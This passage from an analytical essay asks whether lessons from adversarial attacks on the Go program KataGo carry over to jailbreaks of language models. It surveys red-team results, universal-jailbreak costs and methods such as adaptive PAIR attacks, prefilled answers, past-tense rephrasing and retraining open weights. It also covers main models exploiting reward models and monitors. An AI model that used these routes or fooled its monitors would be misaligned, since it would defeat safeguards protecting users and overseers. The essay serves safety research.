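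Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much each attack needed, so their results show that the defenses can fail, but not whether they slow attackers down. Most of the 12 defenses were also single research methods, which may be weaker than the combined safeguards of a commercial product.

Tests of more recent models show a similar gap in some cases but not others. *aiXamine* includes a collection of fixed jailbreaks as well as PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a language model revises its request after each failure. Higher scores mean that the model resisted better:

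| Model | Score against fixed jailbreaks | Score against PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

These models score nearly the same against the fixed jailbreaks but very differently against PAIR. The high scores in the last column don't prove that a model is safe, because PAIR is only one adaptive attack and others are stronger.

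*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and simple disguises of the request almost never worked. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted over repeated attempts.

GPT-5.5 also did much better against fixed attacks than against people. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in July 2026, using only attacks that don't adjust to the model's answers. But according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts had already found one that got past its safeguards against cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had provided for the test. (OpenAI may have fixed that flaw before July.)

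The best evidence against the prediction comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers, then tested it against adaptive attackers that it had not seen in training and that OpenAI describes as quite different. Astra resisted these better than earlier models did, whereas KataGo learned little from each attack about how to stop the next.

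OpenAI's figures for prompt injection are more impressive but less informative about unfamiliar attacks. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, which means the success rate of these attacks fell about 18-fold. However, OpenAI used the same automated approach, GPT-Red, in both training and this test. KataGo also did very well against the kind of adversary it had just trained on.

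The prediction holds for nearly every published defense that Nasr and colleagues tested, but Astra's training seems to work against at least some new attackers. OpenAI ran the Astra tests itself, and an outside team with time to study the model might attack it more successfully.

### More thinking before answering

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, varying how long the models reasoned before answering. They did no adversarial training for these tests.

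More reasoning generally helped the model resist attacks when the right answer was clear. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a math problem while an attacker inserted text meant to change its answer. The attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer, though in some cases it rose at first.

Longer reasoning helped much less when it was unclear what the model should refuse. However long the model reasoned, an automated attacker could usually succeed within a few attempts by rephrasing a harmful request to seem legitimate. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the test's scoring and the model's rules, since much of the requested information had both harmless and harmful uses. If they are right, these cases show a problem with the rules more than a lack of robustness.

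Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning therefore slowed the attacks but didn't prevent them.

More reasoning can also make a model less safe. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust too, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When the intermediate steps were accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. The Go experiments showed no comparable harm from extra search.

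*Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that extra computation helps most after suitable training, and that a model's size did not explain how much it gained from that computation.

### What determined defense costs an attacker

The Go evidence for the fourth prediction was itself mixed, because an adversary needed little extra training to beat the developers' official patches. For language models, AISI measures the cost of an attack as the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak:

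| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the top row, the experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the later system, which took about 40 times as long to break. AISI attributes the increase to additional safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

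The bottom row is probably the best evidence that targeted work made the difference, because the model's general ability is the same in both cases. Developers have put much more effort into blocking help with biological weapons than into preventing most other harms. The subject may also explain some of the difference, since requests with fewer legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

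Still, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then. Davies calls time a rough measure and says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. The hours therefore depend on the attackers' skill and tools as well as the safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

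Timm and colleagues estimated how much it costs to find universal jailbreaks. They assembled 67 publicly known or adapted techniques, which can form more than 100 million combinations, and tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen with expert guidance. The random set yielded 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 each. The smaller expert-guided set yielded 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

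*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defense. This is strong evidence that defenders can make this kind of attack much more expensive.

Finding none in 1,000 random attempts doesn't mean that none exist. The calculation used earlier for the patched KataGo gives an upper limit of

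1 − 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.37%

for the share of combinations that work. If the sample was representative, up to about 370,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to the target, such as AISI's automated technique, so the $14,000 says little about an attacker who uses one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates don't measure how much longer a determined attacker would need to jailbreak Astra than GPT-5.6 Sol.

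Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 concludes that breaking the model's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Separate classifiers detect requests about cyberattacks and pass them to a weaker model, so an attacker has to get past the classifiers as well as the main model. Such extra layers, which KataGo lacked, may be a large part of why language models are harder to attack.

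Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that leading models' safeguards "are not robust", because researchers keep finding ways around them. They add that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. KataGo's developers dealt with the cyclic attack in the same way, one version at a time.

### Language models on chess positions

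Language models can be compared with game programs more directly by giving both the same kind of test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate pairs of chess positions that should have equal or opposite values. Fluri and colleagues had used similar checks on Leela Chess Zero. *Beyond Accuracy* also cites the attack on KataGo as an example of a strong system that fails on unusual inputs.

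The models received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row and gave their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Hu and colleagues called a pair consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (roughly the value of a knight or bishop) of what the symmetry required.

The models were least consistent when the board was rotated by half a turn. The rotation doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights, but the models were consistent on only 1.6% to 10.6% of 500 pairs. They did much better on mirrored boards, where three of them reached 71% to 76%. When Hu and colleagues described the same position in ordinary sentences, consistency ranged from 54% to 97%.

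Many of the failures were mistakes in reading the board, so failing this test does not necessarily mean that a model misjudged the chess. The six models labeled rotated positions illegal or impossible in 1,324 answers. Of these, 818 included the claim that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each color. Rotation reverses the whole list of pieces, which may make a rotated board harder to read than a mirrored one, where the rows stay in the same order.

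The test was also limited because Hu and colleagues evaluated each input only once, so some differences may come from random variation between answers. Five of the six models answered without extended reasoning. The rotated positions were artificial, since the researchers had played random moves and then removed all the pawns. In 223 pairs, rotation removed castling rights, so the two positions were only approximately equal in value.

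The larger difference from KataGo is that these models were poor judges of chess to begin with. Even on the unmodified positions, their evaluations differed from those of the chess program Stockfish by an average of 3.3 to 7.36 pawns. As with the simulated robots, their failures therefore can't show what happens to a superhuman player.

On the changes other than rotation, the models that agreed more closely with Stockfish were also more consistent, except that the top two were in the opposite order. This is weak evidence because it covers only six models, but it suggests that improving at a task can remove some inconsistencies while a player is still weak.

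## Objections to drawing lessons for language models from games

When Scientific American covered the failed Go defenses in July 2024, Gleave said that if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing similar problems such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the work some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois drew the more modest lesson that people don't fully understand the AI systems they build.

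*Beyond the Board* expressed hope that defending Go programs would also produce insights for AI in other domains. Both this hope and Gleave's warning depend on Go programs and language models being alike in relevant ways. Critics can question that similarity on several grounds, and even someone who accepts it may ask why researchers still need games.

### Misjudging a position and failing to refuse

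One objection is that we can learn nothing about jailbreaks from the Go results, because those results concern a lack of skill. KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it rates a doomed group of stones as safe, and better judgment would fix this. A jailbroken language model, however, may correctly recognize a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Learning more chemistry or programming won't make it any better at following the rule against answering.

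*HARC* (2026) provides some support for this. It finds that two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, represent the harmfulness of a request and the refusal of it as separate directions in their internal activations. The same structure appears in five families of models. In some layers, the directions are far enough apart that one signal can be strong while the other is weak.

A little algebra shows why that matters. Let h be the model's internal state, written as a list of numbers, and let v_harm and v_refuse be vectors of length 1 that point in the two directions. The strengths of the signals are h · v_harm and h · v_refuse. If an attack removes the entire refusal signal, the harm signal becomes

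h · v_harm − (h · v_refuse) × (v_refuse · v_harm)

When the directions are at right angles, the last factor is zero and the harm signal does not change. With made-up values of 0.1 for the overlap, 5 for the refusal signal and 4 for the harm signal, the harm signal drops only to 3.5. *HARC* proposes that certain jailbreaks work this way, suppressing refusal whether or not the model detects the harm. Jailbreaks that disguise a request as innocent may instead hide the harm from the model, which would be closer to KataGo's mistake.

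The contrast is also less sharp in Go than the objection assumes. In the gift attack, KataGo's network received the repetition rule as part of its input, but its predictions did not depend on the rule. This loosely resembles a language model's harm signal failing to lead to a refusal.

A better reply is that some language models, such as reward models and monitors, only have to judge text, not refuse requests. A monitor that judges a harmful conversation to be harmless makes the same kind of error as KataGo, so the Go results are better evidence about these models than about a chatbot's refusals.

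FAR AI raised a related objection to its own argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, under the heading "Incompetent adversarial examples". Most known attacks work because the system misunderstands something about the world. A merely incompetent system seems unlikely to endanger humanity, so perhaps these failures are reassuring. FAR AI accepts this intuition and agrees that such failures suggest transformative AI is further away, but adds that people had known about them for a decade and should already have adjusted their forecasts.

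FAR AI responds mainly that the danger comes from the main system, which may end up with the wrong goals by exploiting a helper system. It also worries, to a lesser extent, that a well-intentioned AI may be unable to keep bad actors, including other AI systems, in check if it is easy to trick.

Not every exploitable helper would cause a disaster. FAR AI gives the example of a reward model for a self-driving car that awards 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash, but also 3 points for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. This flaw is annoying but hurts nobody. In Go, a loss by half a point counts the same as a loss by 80 points, so the win rates in these experiments can't show how often an exploit would have serious consequences.

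### Self-play and human text

KataGo learned from its own games, in which large rings of stones hardly ever mattered. Language models learn from text by millions of people, including accounts of fraud, manipulation and, by now, jailbreaks. Developers can also describe a new trick to a language model in a sentence, whereas KataGo's developers had to add positions to its training and keep training it. A Go professional who lost to the cyclic attack would try to work out what went wrong and probably wouldn't lose that way again. If language models learn more like the professional, KataGo's blind spot results mostly from an old and inefficient way of learning.

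Some evidence supports this objection. Larger language models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust in experiments by Howe and colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra resisted some kinds of attack that were not in its training.

However, training on human games did not remove the problem in Go. The convolutional network trained this way still lost most of its games from positions containing a ring. This is a weak test of what broad data can do, because strong human players rarely build such rings either. Attackers of language models can also use text that no person would write, such as the gibberish that GCG produces. Even a very large amount of ordinary text contains few such strings.

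The difference in training is also shrinking, because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning after a model has learned from text. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) treats safety training as a game and cites the AlphaZero work on self-play. Models that learn mostly from each other's attacks and defenses could develop gaps like KataGo's in situations those games never reach.

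The most detailed debate about this took place in 2023, in the comments on the account by Gleave and colleagues. A commenter whom Gleave addresses as Ryan doubted that exploitable helpers were a serious problem for alignment. In his view, they just make training less sample-efficient, because people have to give more feedback to correct the reward model each time the main model learns to fool it. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce the feedback they need, so Ryan saw little benefit in extra safety research on the problem.

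Gleave mostly agreed for the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. At worst, he wrote, the main model would move repeatedly from one exploit to the next, making it "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But he thought the amount of feedback needed could matter a great deal, because fixing the weakness might change how fast that amount grows with task difficulty, for example from exponentially to linearly.

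Wu's 27 combinations of ring traits give an idea of how large that difference could be. Suppose an attack has *k* traits with three possibilities each:

| Number of traits | Corrections needed if each combination needs its own (3^k) | Corrections needed if each possibility has to be learned only once (3k) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 5 | 243 | 15 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 30 |

If fixing one exploit did little to prevent the next, a company would run out of human raters long before it ran out of exploits. KataGo seems to have been closer to this case than to one in which fixes generalize, since it learned to stop each attack without learning much about the next. Language models may do better, but nobody has measured how well fixes generalize in them.

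Gleave also suspected that some tasks need more feedback than others. People mostly hear about the tasks where the method works, but companies under economic pressure may still train models for the other tasks, using less reliable measures of success.

Gleave also worried about work that is too complex for people to judge. The corrections Ryan relies on require someone to notice the bad output, and here no one can. Gleave suggested that the helper could learn to imitate a person who answers "I don't know" to strange inputs, and that AI-assisted oversight could then resolve those cases. The helper would have to recognize attacks as strange, which he considered hard but possibly much easier than resisting them all. I think the Go results are most relevant to the debate here, because KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% even as the attack against it was succeeding.

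Another commenter called the cyclic attack "a curiosity at best" and thought new training would almost certainly fix it. A critic replied by asking for predictions that people could test before anyone builds superintelligent AI. The critic doubted that anyone would offer odds of 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of work would find no further weakness in Go programs. The commenter's prediction failed an early test when Tseng and colleagues beat the May 2024 network, but it may still hold for cyclic attacks on the newest networks.

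### One objective or several

Success is harder to define for a language model than for a Go program, which only has to win. A language model has to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, and people disagree about many of the requests in between. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes attacks on language models harder to define, defend against and measure than attacks on older systems with a single task. They mainly compare language models with image classifiers, but the goal in Go is at least as clear.

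An attack's success is harder to measure against a language model than in a game. Many tests count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. Suppose an attack gets answers to 50 of 100 harmful requests, but only 10 of the answers contain usable instructions. The success rate is 50% if every answer counts, but 10% if only usable instructions do. Rando and colleagues note that people who aren't experts also have trouble judging answers, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. When another language model does the judging, a defense that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly without catching any harmful answers the judge misses.

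Another problem with combined scores, which Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, is that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model gets a lower robustness score even if no attack changes its behavior. A 97% win rate in Go and a 97% attack success rate against a language model therefore measure quite different things.

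The single objective also makes Go easier to defend, because making the AI more robust doesn't have to weaken its normal play. Defenders of language models must also avoid refusing too many harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter makes the right decision 99% of the time for both kinds. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, or about ten harmless requests for each harmful one. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also turn away more ordinary users. If defenders failed in Go without this trade-off, it seems natural to expect, as Gleave did, that they will do worse with language models.

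A language model can decline to answer, while a Go program has to move or pass on every turn. Defenders can also add separate filters to a language model, an option that Schwinn and colleagues list among the arguments against their own position. Filters for text have worked well in practice, although attempts to detect tiny changes to pictures mostly failed.

Rando and colleagues discuss an even more optimistic argument, that preventing jailbreaks is simpler than preventing classifier errors. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it, while a language model only has to never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split the request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard even to define what the model must refuse to answer.

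Go is thus easier for the defender in one respect and harder in another. Nobody knows how to weigh these differences, so Gleave's inference from Go to ChatGPT doesn't follow. The best-protected models have also become harder to jailbreak since then, which counts against the inference.

### Practice against a frozen copy

One objection is that the Go experiments measured what an attacker can do under laboratory conditions that real services don't offer. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against copies of KataGo that never learned from those games. An attacker who made that many attempts on a commercial chatbot would stand out. If the company closed each account after 100 suspicious conversations, a million attempts would take 10,000 accounts, and the company might change its safeguards partway through.

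Wang and colleagues defended assuming a frozen victim because developers usually release models with fixed weights. But a company can still add filters and ban users without changing the weights. In its 2023 agenda, FAR AI also considered it easier to detect exploitation and adapt during use than to prevent it, but warned that a system that keeps learning from its users lets attackers influence its training data.

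Attackers can avoid most of the monitoring by developing their attacks on other systems. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, who optimized attacks on open models and found that they also worked on the largest closed ones. Some companies soon updated their models to resist those attacks, but outsiders still can't tell whether the updates removed the weakness or only hid it. In Go, an attack on KataGo also worked against the closed program FineArt. According to FAR AI, a Go player on its team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the attack to Leela Zero and win frequently.

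Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so attackers have all the conditions they had in Go. They have a private copy, unlimited attempts and no one watching, and the developer can't update a copy that someone has already saved. They can also use methods that weren't allowed in Go, such as writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue, which has worked consistently against the leading open-weight models.

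Attackers can also change a language model itself by retraining it. Rando and colleagues explain that retraining would be pointless in an attack on an image classifier, since the attacker could simply train it to be inaccurate. The same is true in Go, where the attacker could train KataGo to resign on its first move. But someone who wants dangerous instructions from a language model doesn't care if retraining damages its other abilities, as long as the instructions are still correct. Defending against such retraining is much harder than anything KataGo's developers attempted.

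The objection is also weak when applied to a company's own training runs, where nobody bans the main model. It is a good objection to predictions about outsiders who attack a closed, well-monitored service, because those predictions need evidence from such services, which the Go experiments don't provide.

### Whether researchers still need games

Researchers originally used games partly because language models were still worse than people at many tasks, but this reason has largely disappeared. As of late 2026, language models outperform most experts in parts of mathematics and programming, and researchers can test the models' robustness directly in those areas.

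Researchers could test a language model's robustness on math problems that it solves and most experts don't. An attacker would add text that leaves the correct answer unchanged and would not mislead a careful reader, and the researchers would count how many right answers became wrong. They could check each answer with a proof checker or against a known answer. Zaremba and colleagues ran a similar test on earlier models with simpler problems. Tseng and colleagues, who studied Go AIs, recommended in 2024 that researchers study robustness in areas where leading models were becoming superhuman.

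Such a test would replace much of the hard-case argument for Go, because it would no longer matter whether Go programs are unusually fragile. It would not show how well models refuse harmful requests, since a wrong answer in mathematics, like a loss at Go, is a failure of skill.

Schwinn and colleagues describe two general arguments against simplified research problems, and both apply to games. One is that a simple problem can leave out what makes the real one dangerous. Real attackers have to get past filters and monitoring as well as the model, and they use tricks that no one thought to include in the test. For example, people discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models at the time, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Earlier, defenses for image classifiers that did well against tiny changes to pixels sometimes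 failed when someone changed the colors. The other argument is that AI progresses so fast that solutions to small problems may be obsolete before anyone can use them.

Both Schwinn's and Rando's teams nevertheless want more work on simple, well-defined problems. Rando and colleagues distinguish studying attacks to expose real security holes from studying them to understand why systems fail. Research on real products serves the first purpose even if "harmful" has no exact definition. For the second, they recommend problems with clear rules and argue that a field that can't make progress on those is unlikely to make progress on vaguer ones. Neither team proposes going back to board games. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether an attack can make a language model use slurs, which software can detect easily, or reveal a secret key.

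Developers would train a model to keep a key secret unless the user enters a particular hidden phrase. This is especially useful because researchers know in advance that a successful input exists, so if an attack fails, its search method is poor. With a commercial model, a failed attack could also mean that no successful input exists.

Every Go program has some losing line, so a failed attack on KataGo means only that the attacker did not find one.

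Go also has practical advantages. Researchers can download a particular KataGo network and attack the same opponent years later, whereas companies often change their language models without saying so. Publishing a trick that beats KataGo endangers nobody. Automated search for attacks also works well in Go. According to Rando and colleagues, the best attacks on language models often come from human experts because software has trouble searching through possible texts. A defended language model may therefore look robust only because the automated attack was weak.

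Games between language models could combine some of these advantages with a more relevant victim. *ZeroSumEval* (2025) has models compete at chess and poker, and also at games designed for language models. In one of these, Gandalf, a model guards a password while its opponent tries to talk it into revealing the password, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as harmful. Most models guarded the password successfully, and the few that had any success as attackers were mostly reasoning models such as o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1.

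Here too, the guards may have done well because their opponents were poor attackers, and no one trained an adversary against them. In another of the games, one model writes a math problem to stump the other, and the answering models were wrong less than 10% of the time. *ZeroSumEval* attributes this to the models' inability to write questions that were both valid and hard. Newer models would probably do better at both games, and training an attacker against a fixed guard would make the setup much more like the KataGo experiments.

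Researchers no longer need games to find a superhuman system. Games are still useful for developing attack methods, comparing defenses and checking whether an evaluation can detect a known weakness. But researchers have to test a defense on chatbots to learn whether it protects them.

### What carries over from Go

The claim that best withstands these objections is that a system can be extremely capable on average and still have an exploit that takes much less compute to find than the system took to train. KataGo is a clear example, and one example is enough to refute the rule that capability always brings robustness. This is true regardless of whether self-play caused the weakness, the attacker had unusual access, or Go is an unusual domain to study. The objection about kinds of failure does narrow the claim, because KataGo is an example of bad judgment rather than of a broken rule.

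An existence claim says nothing about how common such systems are. Going from "this can happen" to "this will probably happen in language models" takes either the hard-case argument, with its uncertain premise about Go, or direct tests of language models. The more specific findings depend even more on the details of Go:

| Finding in Go | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A highly capable system can have a cheap exploit | Yes | A single case refutes the opposite rule |
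| Stopping a known attack is much easier than stopping an attacker who adapts | As a prediction to test | It depends on how well the defended system generalizes |
| The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits | No | The number describes one program at one level of search |
| The attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training | No | The ratio depends on the victim's training and on the attack method |
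| Rings, early passes and gifts of two stones beat KataGo | No | These attacks depend on the rules of Go |

The compute ratio is probably the easiest of these to misuse, because it looks like a general estimate of what it costs to break an AI system. Suppose a language model cost $10 million to train. At KataGo's ratio, an attack would cost $1.4 million. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by randomly combining known techniques, at an estimated cost of $58 each, about 24,000 times less. Someone who relied on the Go figure would conclude that only a well-funded organization could break such a model.
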